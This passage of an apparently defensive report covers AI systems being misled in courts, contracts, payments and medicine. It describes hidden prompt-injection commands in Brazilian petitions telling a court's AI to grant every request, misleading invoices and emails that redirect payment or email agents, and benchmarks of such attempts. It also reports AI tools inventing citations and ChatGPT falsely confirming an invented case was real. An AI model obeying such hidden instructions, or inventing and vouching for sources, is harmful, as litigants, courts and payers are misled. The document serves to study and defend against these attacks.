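The text was probably written mainly for the defendant's AI but placed where the court's AI would read it too. Lerer's account includes no explanation from the two lawyers, so the wording is the best evidence of their intent. The judge did not need to decide which AI the text was meant for, because he held that the offence was complete once the lawyers filed the hidden command, whether or not it worked.

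The hidden text could not have worked on the defendant, who never responded to the claim or came to the hearing. The worker won part of his case on the visible arguments. But the intended target still matters when designing safeguards, because if a court strips hidden text only from the copy its own software reads, a defendant who downloads the original petition and gives it to a chatbot is still exposed.

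#### Who found the text?

Accounts also differ on how the hidden text was found. Jetstream Security's *AI Advisory*, based on a translation of the ruling, credits Galileu with identifying it. Elias, Matias Advogados write that the tool "reportedly" did so. Lerer writes that something came to light while Galileu was processing the petition, and that a clerk then made the words visible by changing how the document was displayed. Sagin credits the court's examination and doubts that Brazilian courts generally have filters that catch hidden text automatically. He believes the courts' protection comes mostly from requiring people to review what the AI produces.

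These accounts could all be partly right if Galileu's output made a clerk suspicious. Even if the tool found the text unaided, one success is little evidence of how reliable it is, because nobody knows how many similar petitions it has missed.

#### Further cases

In a case in Salvador, in the state of Bahia, the target was more clearly the court's AI. A lawyer hid an instruction in an appeal telling the reader's AI to grant every request, which only a court could do. OECD's *Lawyer Sanctioned for Prompt Injection Attempt to Manipulate Court AI System* (2026), a machine-written summary, reports that Galileu detected the attempt and that the court fined the lawyer. The court's technology staff confirmed the hidden text was there.

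In June, a judge in Sousa, Paraíba, fined another lawyer a total of R$32,800 over hidden commands in a petition, according to PB Agora's *Advogado é multado em quase R$ 33 mil por inserir comandos ocultos* (2026). PB Agora's *Caso inédito* (2026) reports that an appeal judge refused to suspend the penalty. Bar associations also suspended lawyers before finishing their investigations. The one in Rondônia suspended a lawyer in June, and PB Agora's *Advogados da PB são suspensos por suspeita de tentarem manipular IA* (2026) reports that two more were suspended in Paraíba in July.

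In all of these cases, somebody found the text. Brazil may have produced so many cases in three months because its lawyers know that the courts use AI, or because its courts started looking after the first ruling. The lawyers who were caught may also have been more careless than those who were not.

On 9 June, Brazil's National Council of Justice approved proposals to the courts for preventing, detecting and responding to hidden commands, set out in *Nota Técnica CNJ 2635739* (Conselho Nacional de Justiça, 2026). CIJMG (2026), a centre that advises judges in the state of Minas Gerais, considers the judge's own conduct in using AI the most effective barrier. This is sensible advice if the judge reads the petition as well as the summary, because a judge who reads only the summary cannot notice what a hidden instruction made the model leave out.

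### How an invented citation misleads later readers

An invented citation usually starts as a hallucination. If a lawyer files it, everyone who relies on the filing has received false evidence. The opponent's AI may summarise the case as though it were real, and a judge's assistant may copy it into a draft ruling. Once the judge signs, the false precedent is part of a real court ruling, which a research tool may later retrieve and reasonably treat as reliable.

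In the divorce case Shahid v. Esaam, a trial court in the US state of Georgia refused to reopen the divorce, relying on two cases that did not exist. The husband's lawyer had apparently drafted the court's order. American judges often ask the winning side for a draft, which they can edit or sign. When the wife appealed, the same lawyer filed a brief with more invented cases. In June 2025 the Georgia Court of Appeals cancelled the order, sent the dispute back to the trial court and fined the lawyer $2,500. The appeal judges suspected that generative AI had produced the citations but had no proof.

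The trial judge could have been misled without AI, because a busy judge who trusts the lawyers to cite real cases will accept a false one whether it comes from a person or a machine. The wife's appeal exposed the error, but many people who lose in a trial court cannot afford to appeal.

#### When the court's own staff introduce the error

In July 2025, two American federal judges withdrew rulings that contained serious errors. The opinion by Julien Neals of New Jersey, in a securities case, contained quotations that did not appear in the cases it cited. The order by Henry Wingate of Mississippi, about a state law on diversity programmes, named people who were not parties to the case. In October both judges told the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee that their staff had used AI. An intern had used ChatGPT for the New Jersey opinion, and a law clerk had used the search assistant Perplexity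 for the Mississippi order.

The mistakes probably began as hallucinations, and no opponent misled these courts. They matter here because they could spread into other legal work. A lawyer who looks up an opinion by Judge Neals will find that it is genuine, and may copy a false quotation from it without suspecting anything. Withdrawing an opinion does not remove copies that people have downloaded or that an AI system has saved.

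#### More recent cases

Invented citations still reach courts despite years of publicity. In *Gardner v. Combs*, a federal ruling from December 2025, Gordon (2025) dealt with a lawyer who had cited a non-existent criminal case. The citation gave a volume number, a page and a year. Such details make an invented case more convincing but also easy to expose, since anyone can check that page of that volume.

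A warning does not always stop people from citing non-existent cases. Ferstendig (2026), in *New York State Law Digest*, describes a January 2026 decision in which a New York appeal court imposed sanctions after a defendant kept citing them after learning of the problem. A federal judge in Alabama suspended a lawyer from practising before the court for six months over fabricated citations and obstruction of the inquiry into them. Elias, Matias Advogados report that the lawyer deleted his ChatGPT account days after the judge ordered him to produce records from it.

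Partly false citations are harder to spot. In May 2026, Correio da Manhã (2026) reported on a petition to Brazil's Superior Court of Justice seeking the release of a man under investigation for drug trafficking. The petition cited 16 rulings. The judge, Rogerio Schietti Cruz, refused the release and found something wrong with every citation. Some named the wrong judge or the wrong division of the court, while others quoted passages that the rulings did not contain.

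Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps the best-known count, a public database of court decisions about invented material in filings. It passed 500 decisions in the autumn of 2025 and has kept growing. Many of the filings came from people without lawyers. The database includes only cases in which a court noticed the problem and wrote about it, so the number of false citations in court files must be higher. Part of the growth may come from judges checking more carefully.

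### How often legal research tools err

Legal research products try to prevent invented citations by searching a database of real cases before the model writes its answer. This helps, but the model can still misdescribe a real case. In 2024, researchers at Stanford tested leading products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and found hallucinations in 17 to 33 per cent of answers, depending on the product. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong about the law or cited a source that did not support it, so most of these errors did not involve invented cases.

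Those figures are now out of date, because both the models and the products have changed. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI compared ChatGPT and three newer legal research products with lawyers on questions about American law. All four AI systems scored higher overall than the lawyers, who scored 69 per cent. ChatGPT was about as accurate as the specialised products but worse at citing suitable authorities. Vals AI did not test the LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters products, so its results do not show how much these have improved since 2024.

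The scores are also the wrong measure for a lawyer about to sign a brief, who needs to know how often a citation is false. If a good tool gets one citation in a hundred wrong and the errors are independent, a brief with 40 citations has about a one-in-three chance of containing at least one error. Lawyers would have fewer errors to correct with a better tool, but they would still need to check every citation.

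### Contracts with misleading text

A contract can mislead an AI reviewer even when the file includes every amendment. Suppose a supplier returns a 60-page draft after changing the definition of "loss" on page 4 to exclude lost profits. Read alone, the liability clause on page 50 seems to make the supplier liable for all losses, and the model reports that it does. The customer signs and discovers the definition two years later, when a failed delivery costs it $3 million in profit.

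CLAUSE, a 2025 benchmark, tests how well AI models notice inconsistencies in contracts. It contains more than 7,500 versions of real contracts, taken from two public collections and altered to include legal flaws of ten kinds. Leading models often missed the subtle flaws, and did even worse at explaining why a flaw mattered in law. The flaws are in plain view, so the benchmark does not measure whether models obey hidden instructions.

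Elliott's trick could also work in a contract. Elias, Matias Advogados warn that a contract could influence a review tool to overlook important risks, but do not say that this has happened. The tests of indirect prompt injection described earlier suggest that a leading model would usually resist, but a supplier can send the same template to hundreds of customers and needs only some of them to miss the change.

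A company that wrote the first draft can protect itself by using ordinary software to compare it with the version the supplier returned and list every changed word, including the new definition on page 4. The AI system can then explain the changes, but it should not be used to identify them. The software must compare the full text of both files, because comparing printed pages would miss a hidden instruction.

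This doesn't help when the supplier wrote the first draft. The company can instead give the model its own list of questions, such as whether the contract covers lost profits, and ask it to quote every definition that affects the answer. For routine contracts, a lawyer then needs to read only the quoted passages, but somebody should still read the whole of a contract worth millions.

### Checks peculiar to law

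AI work is easier to check in law than in medicine or payments, because courts publish most of the sources that lawyers rely on. A lawyer can look up a precedent in minutes without needing permission. Three checks cover most of the problems above, and each misses some that another catches.

| Problem | Looking up the citation | Reading the cited passage | Comparing visible and extracted text |
|---|---|---|---|
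| The case does not exist | Catches it | Catches it, as there is nothing to read | Misses it |
| The case is real but the quotation is invented | Misses it | Catches it | Misses it |
| A later court has overruled the case | Catches it if the database shows later decisions | Usually misses it | Misses it |
| The document contains a hidden instruction | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it |
| The document contains a false claim in plain view | Misses it | Catches it only if the claim is about the cited source | Misses it |

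#### Looking up every citation at its source

The lookup has to use a court's website or an established legal database, not the model that supplied the citation. In Mata v. Avianca (2023), a New York lawyer asked ChatGPT whether a case it had invented was real, and it answered that it was. Ordinary software can extract each reference and search for it. If the search finds nothing, or finds a case with different parties, a person should investigate before anyone signs.

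Lawyers check their own citations first, since they are responsible for them. They should also check the opponent's, because an invented precedent that nobody challenges may end up in the ruling. Courts gain most from checking drafts that one side has prepared. In the Georgia divorce, looking up two cases would have spared the wife an appeal.

#### Reading the cited passage

Checking only that the cited rulings exist would have passed some of the 16 citations Schietti examined, because a citation can attribute an invented quotation to a real ruling. Software can search the ruling for the quoted words and flag any that are missing. It is worse at judging whether a genuine passage supports the argument. The passage may come from a dissent, or describe an argument that the court went on to reject.

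Reading the sources for 40 citations, at five minutes each, takes a lawyer three hours and twenty minutes. At $300 an hour, that adds $1,000 to the cost of the brief, less than half the fine in the Georgia case. Lawyers have to spend some of the time they save by drafting with AI on this reading. A firm that promises its clients the whole saving will be tempted to skip it.

#### Comparing the visible page with the extracted text

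To find hidden text in a single document, Sagin advises selecting everything in the file, copying it and pasting it into a plain text editor, where text that was invisible on the page will usually appear. He says this takes five seconds, which is about right for spotting a stray paragraph in a short petition but too short for a 400-page file.

For large collections, software can turn each page into an image, read the words in the image and compare them with the text stored in the file. A person then reviews any words that appear only in the stored text. Some will be harmless, such as image descriptions for blind readers, and poor scans will cause false alarms. After the Connecticut ruling, Holland & Hart's *Hidden in Plain Sight* advised litigators to inspect evidence from the other side as well as filings.

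A firm can also give the model only the words read from the images, so that invisible text never reaches it. Sagin notes that invisible text does not fool systems built this way, but that few systems work like this because reading the stored text is easier. The method is somewhat less accurate with tables, handwriting and faint print, but for documents from an opponent the protection is usually worth the lost accuracy.

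None of this stops an instruction in plain view, such as one in a footnote on page 212 that no person reads. Sagin suggests telling the model to treat the document only as material to analyse and to ignore any commands in it. This warning is easy to add, but Sagin overstates its value when he calls it effective. The model may still ignore it, so a lawyer shouldn't rely on it.

A lawyer who finds hidden text should keep the original file unchanged, because converting or cleaning it may destroy the evidence. Sagin recommends asking the court for a technical examination and attaching proof of what the text contained. The firm should also check whether its AI system had already processed the document, and redo any summary or draft that relied on it.

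## Limiting what the system may decide and adding checks outside the model

A phone call to a supplier, a list of permitted drugs and a citation lookup still work when the model has accepted something false. An organisation can protect its other decisions the same way if it plans for the model to fail occasionally. Steve Wilson, who founded OWASP's widely used ranking of security risks in language-model applications, recommends this approach in an announcement by the open-source security community (OWASP, 2026). The 2026 edition is the first to weigh experts' opinions against a large body of real incidents. Its third-ranked risk is excessive agency, which means giving a system more tools, permissions or independence than its job requires.

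A company needs to list the decisions its system makes before buying a check, because otherwise it can't tell which ones the check leaves uncovered.

### List the decisions

To pay an invoice, a system makes many smaller decisions. It picks the supplier record that matches the name on the invoice, decides whether the invoice is a duplicate, and may decide that the case is routine enough to skip human review. That last decision is easy to leave off a list of what the system decides, because when it is wrong, nothing visible happens and no person sees the case.

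The list should also cover what the system could do but isn't meant to. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* gives the example of an assistant that summarises a user's incoming email through a plug-in that can also send messages. A misleading email could make the assistant forward private correspondence to a stranger. OWASP also warns about tools that developers tried and stopped using but left available to the agent. A product description probably won't mention these unintended capabilities, so whoever compiles the list should work from the permissions on the system's accounts.

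### Grade each decision

The criticality of an error can be graded roughly by the loss it causes, whether it can be reversed and how long it takes to discover. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners instead suggest potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. Likelihood is hard to estimate when someone may be looking for a weakness, because one successful method can quickly make a rare error common. Time to discovery is easier to estimate because a company can check how long it took to find similar past mistakes.

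The grade for loss should reflect a bad case as well as an average one. If most invoices are for £2,000 but the system could also pay one for £400,000, the larger amount matters more when deciding what the system may approve.

### List the inputs and who can write them

For each decision, the organisation then lists everything the model reads and who can write or change it. The list includes every outsider with access, however reputable, because a criminal may have taken over the email account of even an honest supplier of twenty years' standing.

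IMDA recommends taint tracing, which means following untrusted data through every step to see where it ends up. For example, an agent may copy a phone number from a web portal into a supplier's record, and a clerk may later rely on it to confirm a change of bank account. The record therefore has to show where the number came from and whether anyone has confirmed it. A model's summary of an outsider's document needs the same information, because the summary is no more reliable than the document.

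The inventory should also include dates. Cyber Sierra, a Singapore company, found that the AI system it built to answer security questionnaires gave wrong answers when it used expired versions of internal documents. IMDA reports that the developers recorded each document's version and expiry date so that the system would use only current versions. This is more dependable than asking the model to prefer recent documents, but someone has to keep the dates correct.

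Removing inputs that an agent doesn't need gives outsiders fewer places to put text it will read. For example, an agent may be able to do its job without the free-text notes on an invoice.

### Set the decision authority

A system should have the least authority that still delivers most of the benefit. Bank of Singapore uses AI agents to read clients' tax filings and company reports and draft a memo on where the clients' wealth came from. According to IMDA, the agents can't start work on their own or decide whether to accept a client, and bank staff check the result. The bank probably loses little of the benefit by limiting the agents this way, because reading and drafting took up much of the time.

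Some decisions should never be left to the system. Dayos, the automation firm that graded its internal IT requests, does not let its agent handle about 10 per cent of them, such as changes to security settings, because it judged them too severe and too hard to reverse.

The table grades five decisions in this way. The entries are illustrative, and an organisation would substitute its own.

| Decision | Loss from one error | Can anyone reverse it? | Time to discovery | Outsiders who can write the input | Suitable authority |
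|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay a known supplier | The invoice amount | Sometimes | Weeks | The supplier and impostors | Execute, within limits |
| Change a supplier's bank account | Every later payment | Rarely, once money has gone | Until the supplier complains | Anyone who can email the company | Draft |
| Renew blood pressure tablets | Harm to a patient | Not once the patient has taken them | Weeks or months | The patient and other clinics | Recommend, or approve if recent readings are on file |
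| Summarise an opponent's brief | A missed argument | Yes, until the reply is due | Days, or never | The opponent | Inform |
| File a brief with a court | Possibly the whole claim | Partly | Days | Authors of anything the draft relies on | Draft |

The agent must not decide for itself when it needs permission, because a document that misleads it about a payment could also mislead it about whether the payment needs approval. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners leave that decision to the system's designers or operators. They would also bar agents from changing their own privileges.

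A single agent should also not hold every permission in a process. Companies have long barred the employee who adds a supplier from also paying it, so that fraud takes two people. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can't Break* (2026) warns that an AI system able to create vendors, approve invoices and release payments can undo this separation by putting all three steps under one identity. Splitting the work between two agents restores some of the protection, but only if the second relies on different evidence, because a forged letter that both read could mislead both.

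### Put checks between the decision and its effect

An external check is a test made by ordinary software or an independent source, whose result the model cannot change. It runs after the model makes a decision and before that decision takes effect. For example, a payment program can reject any request above £5,000. An instruction telling the agent never to pay more than that is not an external check, because the model may fail to follow it. IMDA prefers such fixed rules for higher-risk actions, and reserves checks made by a model for risks that are hard to put into a rule, such as harmful language.

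The check has to run on every request. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an organisation that verified a customer-support agent's permissions only when the system started. An attacker who later took over one component could still use those permissions to reach billing and refunds. Checking only at startup would also be unsafe if the agent were misled rather than broken into, since a payee who was acceptable in January may not be in June. If the checking software stops working, payments should wait until it is back.

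#### Approved-recipient lists

An approved-recipient list limits payments to accounts that the company has already confirmed. It should hold account numbers as well as names, because anyone can put a familiar name on an invoice. It is the strongest of the payment checks, because the company won't pay an account that isn't on the list, however convincing the invoice is.

A list of approved payees delays new suppliers, who wait while somebody confirms their details, and employees who urgently need something from a shop the company has never used. A company that never removes anyone may have 3,000 payees on its list after ten years, including firms that have closed or changed hands. Removing those it hasn't paid for a year reduces the risk, though a few will have to be confirmed again. The agent may propose new payees but must not be able to add them to the list.

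#### Limits per payment and per period

A limit on the size of each payment is little use on its own, because an agent that may send £5,000 at a time can send £100,000 in twenty payments overnight. A daily limit of £20,000 would stop it after four. OWASP says that limiting the rate of actions reduces the damage from harmful ones and gives people time to notice, though it doesn't prevent them.

IMDA reports that Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy company, sets a new limit for each monthly payroll run. Before the run begins, the human resources director authorises a maximum total, equal to base salaries plus a margin, and secure hardware blocks anything above it. This suits payroll because the company knows roughly what it will owe. False expense claims could still get through if they fit within the margin. On a payroll of £1 million, a 5 per cent margin leaves room for £50,000 of them.

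Supplier payments are less predictable. A daily limit that works in the second week of the month may hold up half the genuine payments at month-end. A few false invoices could also use up the day's limit and delay payments to everyone else. Separate limits for established and new payees reduce both problems.

#### Checking facts against the system of record

A system of record is the database an organisation treats as authoritative for a particular fact, such as the purchasing system for what it ordered or the pharmacy record for what a patient last received. The check looks up the fact there and ignores any claim about it in the conversation. If someone claims by email that the finance director approved a payment, the payment software looks for an approval entered under the director's login.

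Software outside the model has to look up the approval. If the agent searches the record and reports "approval found", that report is only more text in the conversation and doesn't prove that the approval exists. As with purchase orders, the agent must also be unable to edit the record.

Connecting these databases takes work, and they contain errors of their own. A strict check will sometimes reject a genuine request because a warehouse worker forgot to record a delivery. Employees need a quick way to correct the record, or they will press for a way around the check.

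### Separate reading from acting

The checks described so far stop a bad decision after the model has made it. A company can also design the system so that outside material has less influence on the decision. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) sets out the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences.

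In the simplest arrangement, one model reads the invoice but has no tools. It can only fill in a form with a supplier number, an amount and a date. Ordinary software checks that the amount is a number and the date is a date, then passes the form to a second component that can request payment but never receives the invoice. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners call these roles "Reader" and "Actuator". An instruction hidden in the invoice can't reach the Actuator because the form has no field that would hold it.

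Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an agent that must find this month's invoices among a company's files and email them to the accounts department. If one model reads all the files and also sends the email, a malicious file could make it send confidential documents to an outsider. In the safer design, a separate model reads each file and returns only a yes or no on whether it is an invoice. At worst, a malicious file is then wrongly counted as an invoice, which its author could also have achieved by writing a false one.

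In another design, the agent commits to a plan before it reads any data. If a user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, the plan has two steps, reading the calendar and emailing the boss. A misleading calendar entry can't add a third step or change the recipient, but it can still change the content of the email.

These designs make the system less flexible. An agent that can't revise its plan after reading a document can't respond sensibly to an invoice marked "see the attached credit note", and a form with three fields loses anything that doesn't fit in them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this because they think general-purpose agents built on current models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees. Paying invoices is a narrow enough task that the restrictions do little harm, but they do more harm in legal research, where what a lawyer looks up next depends on what they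 found in the last case.

#### When several agents work together

Separation can fail when one agent passes work to another. For example, the first agent may treat a supplier's text as untrusted but include some of it in a request to a second agent, which treats the whole request as an instruction. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem with a system called CaMeL. In CaMeL, one model writes a fixed program from the user's request, and another model, which has no access to tools, reads the untrusted material.

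Hidden instructions succeeded in 12.9 per cent of attempts against groups of agents without CaMeL and in 0.2 per cent when each agent used it separately. The rate fell to 0.0 per cent when the researchers added their own method, which keeps outside text labelled with its origin as it passes from agent to agent. This closed a gap that they had shown an attacker could exploit. The full method made agents somewhat worse at completing their tasks, though the loss was modest for the strongest models.

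The experiment counted hijacked actions, so it says little about false evidence.

### The APort Vault benchmark

*APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) is the largest published test of an external check on payments. Between March and August 2026, people competed for $6,500 in prizes by trying to talk an AI agent at a simulated bank into making payments it shouldn't. Uchibeke replayed 4,371 of their attempts against 14 models from eight developers, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. Each model ran both alone and with software that checked every transfer it requested against a written policy on recipients and amounts.

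The main result comes from three settings where the policy allowed payments to some recipients and forbade the rest. Payments reached a forbidden recipient in 140 of 76,842 runs (about one in 550) with the model alone, and in none of 69,297 runs with the check.

Uchibeke founded APort Technologies, which makes the check, and also designed, ran and analysed the benchmark, as the paper discloses. The paper counts outcomes from completed transfers, which requires no judgement, and most of the data is public, so others can recalculate the main figures. The conflict of interest matters less than usual for the zero result, because software that rejects every account missing from a list should let none through. The result mainly confirms that the software worked and that nothing the contestants wrote could get around it. At one of the three settings, the tested version was stricter than the published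 one because it demanded an extra code.

The check refused only 187 of the 25,640 transfers that the models requested, 148 of them because of the recipient, so its score of zero did not come from blocking everything. Payments went through in 25,370 of the runs with the check. It worked because it looked at the account about to receive the money and ignored the conversation. It didn't make the models more cautious, since they asked to make payments about as often with the check as without it.

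The models alone did better than many people would expect. Five of the 14 never paid a forbidden recipient, and nearly half of the 140 failures came from a single contestant's session. Choosing one of those five models and skipping the check would still be risky, because the test covered only a few thousand attempts made for a small prize, and a criminal after £500,000 would try harder. No attempt in these settings succeeded against more than five models, so changing models would probably stop a known attack but give no assurance about the next one. Even when a test records no failures, the true failure rate could be low rather than zero, though the rule inside the check is a better reason for confidence than the count.

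Every request in the benchmark came from somebody trying to misuse the agent, so the results don't show how many genuine payments the check would hold up. The software itself adds almost no delay, with a median of 53 milliseconds in Uchibeke's earlier work. The contestants also spoke to the agent directly instead of planting text in invoices. That should make little difference to a check that never reads the text, but the figure of one in 550 may not apply to invoices.

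Uchibeke notes that such a check can still fail if the policy is wrong or too broad, if the agent has another route to the money, or if no rule can describe the action.

### What the checks save and what they cost

Suppose a company receives 10,000 invoices a month, of which 10 carry misleading content. The model follows 2 per cent of those, and the average loss is £20,000. The expected loss is

*10 × 0.02 × £20,000 = £4,000 a month.*

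In practice, the company loses nothing in most months and takes a hit about once every five months.

The company could also add an approved-recipient list. Suppliers already on the list send two of the ten misleading invoices in this example. If the other eight ask for payment to an unlisted account, and confirming the account exposes all eight, the expected loss falls to 2 × 0.02 × £20,000, or £800. However, the company also has to hold about 100 genuine invoices a month from new suppliers for two days each, while an employee spends 20 minutes on each one. At £30 an hour, that work costs £1,000 a month.

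The effect of a cap depends on how the losses vary. Suppose nine losses in ten are £5,000 and the tenth is £155,000, which gives the same average of £20,000. With a cap of £50,000, a person must approve any larger payment. In the worst case, a fraudster who would have asked for £155,000 asks for just under £50,000 instead, and the average loss is about £9,500. If 100 genuine invoices a month exceed the cap, and each waits a day for a five-minute review, the reviews cost £250 a month. A cap of £5,000 would send 1,500 genuine invoices a month for review and cost £3,750.

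| Checks | Expected loss a month | Staff cost a month | Total | Delay (invoices × days held) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | £4,000 | £0 | £4,000 | 0 |
| Recipient list | £800 | £1,000 | £1,800 | 200 |
| £50,000 cap | £1,900 | £250 | £2,150 | 100 |
| List and £50,000 cap | £380 | £1,250 | £1,630 | 300 |
| List and £5,000 cap | £200 | £4,750 | £4,950 | 1,700 |

The strictest combination costs more than having no checks, even without counting the irritation of suppliers whose invoices are delayed. Adding the £50,000 cap to the list saves another £170 a month but adds 100 invoice-days of delay, so on average it saves money only if each invoice-day costs the company less than £1.70 in lost discounts and complaints.

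However, averages understate the cap's value. Without any checks, this company would lose £155,000 about once every four years. A business that couldn't survive that loss should have the cap, even if the cap costs slightly more than it saves in a normal month.

The 2 per cent is the least certain number in the calculation. If a better model reduced it to 0.2 per cent, the expected loss without checks would be £400 a month, less than the cost of running the list. If a fraudster found a method that worked half the time, the expected loss would be £100,000 a month without checks, or £9,500 with the list and the £50,000 cap. A company that drops its checks because the current model does well is assuming that nobody will find such a method before the company notices.

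### What the checks cannot catch

A recipient list can confirm that a payment goes to an approved account, but not that the money is owed. In the APort Vault runs with the check, all 25,370 that completed a payment began with someone trying to misuse the agent. Uchibeke did not try to establish which payments were legitimate. In a real company, a consultant on the list who worked 30 hours could bill for 38 and pass the check, because the account is correct and the amount is below the cap.

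In medicine, the equivalent is a plausible but false account of symptoms, as when the patient plays down her dizziness to get her tablets renewed. In law, it is a brief that misdescribes a real case, an error that a citation lookup will not catch.

A tighter rule won't fix these cases, because the deciding fact is either missing from every independent record or a matter of judgement. The organisation can instead ask the manager who received the consultant's work, have a nurse take the patient's blood pressure, or have a lawyer read the case. Where that is too slow or expensive, it can reduce the system's authority or accept the remaining risk. IMDA says an organisation should accept that risk only after deciding that it is tolerable. A company may well tolerate eight overbilled hours now and then, but a clinic shouldn't treat an unreported side effect the same way. For drugs where such a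 side effect would be dangerous, the clinic should leave the renewal to a clinician who can examine the patient.

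## Testing whether the system can be misled, before release and in use

An organisation needs some idea of how often its system errs to judge whether a remaining risk is tolerable. Testing is a cheaper way to find out than waiting for losses. A useful test measures how often misleading material causes a wrong decision in the organisation's own process, and how much genuine work the defences delay.

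### Test the whole workflow

A developer's published score depends heavily on the environment in which the developer tested the model. The technology news site VentureBeat compared two of Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 prompt injection attempts failed. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, and an attacker allowed 200 attempts succeeded 78.6 per cent of the time. Extra safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1 per cent. The coding result alone would therefore be a poor guide to the risk from an agent that clicks through a supplier's web portal.

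Test cases should therefore arrive by the same route as real work. For an invoice system, testers can email false invoices to a copy of the accounts inbox, so that the test also covers the text extraction, the supplier records and the payment limits. The copy must have no connection to the bank. Suppose the model approves eight of 100 false invoices, the approved-recipient list stops six of those and a reviewer stops one. The company needs to know both that 1 per cent of the false invoices would be paid and that this would rise to 8 per cent if the list and the reviewer both failed.

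Testing only the model can also miss a defence that works. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine arrangements of defences against an AI attacker that tried to extract secrets from the models and learned from its failures over more than 20,000 attacks. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Ordinary software that inspected each reply before it went out let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Secrets are probably much easier to catch this way than a false but plausible diagnosis, because the software can look for specific text.

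Testers should also report results for each kind of harm separately. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes five tasks that attackers tried to make an agent perform. The attacks succeeded 57 per cent of the time on average, but the tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's files and demanding a ransom. Two invoice systems could have the same average even if attacks sometimes make one record the wrong due date and sometimes make the other change a supplier's bank account.

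### Paired tests

A paired test runs the same case with and without the misleading material. Without the clean version, testers can't tell whether the material caused an error. A system that approves a false invoice for £300 may approve everything under £500. The two versions should otherwise be identical. If the false invoice is a blurry scan and the clean one isn't, the blur may explain the result.

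Suppose a company takes 200 past invoices for which it knows the right decision, and adds misleading text to a copy of each.

| | Right with the text | Wrong with the text |
|---|---|---|
| Right without the text | 176 | 14 |
| Wrong without the text | 2 | 8 |

The system gets 190 invoices right without the text and 178 with it, a fall of six percentage points. It gets 14 invoices right only without the text and two right only with it. Those two are probably due to chance, because a model can answer differently on identical input. If the text had no effect, changes would be equally likely in both directions, and at least 14 of the 16 would go from right to wrong only about once in 500 tests, so the company can be fairly sure that the text misled its system.

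Some researchers alter only the cases that a model first gets right, as *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* did with medical examination questions. This method fits the definition of being misled, but a model may answer a hard question correctly by luck, then get it wrong the next time with nothing changed. Running the unaltered cases several times shows how much of the drop in accuracy would have happened without the alterations.

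### Rewritten patient messages

Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, ran a large paired test. They took 1,954 medical cases, including questions that patients had posted on Reddit, and had GPT-4o rewrite them in up to four ways, by swapping the patient's gender, removing it, making the message more emphatic or making it more hesitant. They left out the gender rewrites where gender might matter medically. Including the originals, they had 6,232 versions.

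Five models then answered three yes-or-no questions about each version: whether the patient could manage at home, whether they should see a clinician in person, and whether they needed a test or referral. Each model answered three times, and its majority answer counted. Ten physicians judged 2,454 of the versions, with about three physicians judging each. No physician saw two versions of the same case, so none could repeat an earlier answer. The physicians' majority view of the original case served as the right answer.

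A rewrite can accidentally change the medical content of a case, for example by making a pain sound worse. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only cases in which the physicians' majority answer was the same before and after the rewrite.

| Who answered | Accuracy on the original cases | Change after rewriting, where the physicians' majority held |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 90.5% | +0.8 points |
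| GPT-4o | 91.7% | −3.6 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.9% | −13.0 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 89.7% | −3.5 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 78.1% | −14.2 points |
| MedGemma-27B | 74.2% | −1.3 points |

Qwen and Llama were almost equally accurate on the original cases, but Qwen's accuracy fell nearly four times as much when the wording changed. A hospital that compared only their accuracy on the original cases would have missed this difference. MedGemma's accuracy changed least, but it was the lowest to begin with. These are net changes, so a small one may hide answers that switched from right to wrong and others that switched from wrong to right.

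The comparison favours the physicians because it uses only cases in which their majority held steady, which almost guarantees that they will appear steady. A fairer comparison uses all the cases with a gender rewrite. On those, Llama was as steady as the physicians, with both losing about 2.2 points on average, while Qwen and DeepSeek were much less steady, losing 10.4 and 15.0 points.

The effect of tone is harder to judge. GPT-4o's accuracy about whether the patient needed a visit was 80.5 per cent on emphatic messages and 96.4 per cent on the originals. But Gourabathina and colleagues rewrote the tone in only two of their four collections, while the figure for the originals covers all four. The physicians' accuracy on the same question was also lower, at 87.8 per cent compared with 94.0, perhaps because those two collections are harder. Anyone copying the design should compare each altered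 case with its own original.

All five models are now old, so the method is more useful than the scores. The rewrites contained no false statements. To test whether false evidence misleads a system, a hospital can keep the rest of the design and replace the rewrites with documents such as a referral letter that gives the wrong kidney function.

### Realistic and hostile cases

Many tests of whether medical AI can be misled use situations that clinicians would rarely meet. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine* (Chang, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies found by September 2025. It counted a test as plausible if a practising clinician could plausibly put its question to a model during routine work. The question could contain false information, since patients misremember and hospitals make mistakes when they hand patients over. Only 11 studies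 qualified, and another three mixed plausible tests with implausible ones.

Of the 19 studies that failed, 15 did so because of an intention to deceive. These included *When Helpfulness Backfires*, which used illogical drug requests, and the experiment by Clusmann and colleagues, which hid instructions in images. Three others used material in a form that no clinic produces, such as a symptom replaced by a code where a real record would say "not documented".

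Chang and colleagues rejected the remaining dataset, an earlier one by Gourabathina's team, because it swapped patients' genders. That seems too strict. In a paired test the model reads one version at a time, so only the individual versions need to be realistic, and each can describe an ordinary patient even though no patient's record changes this way overnight.

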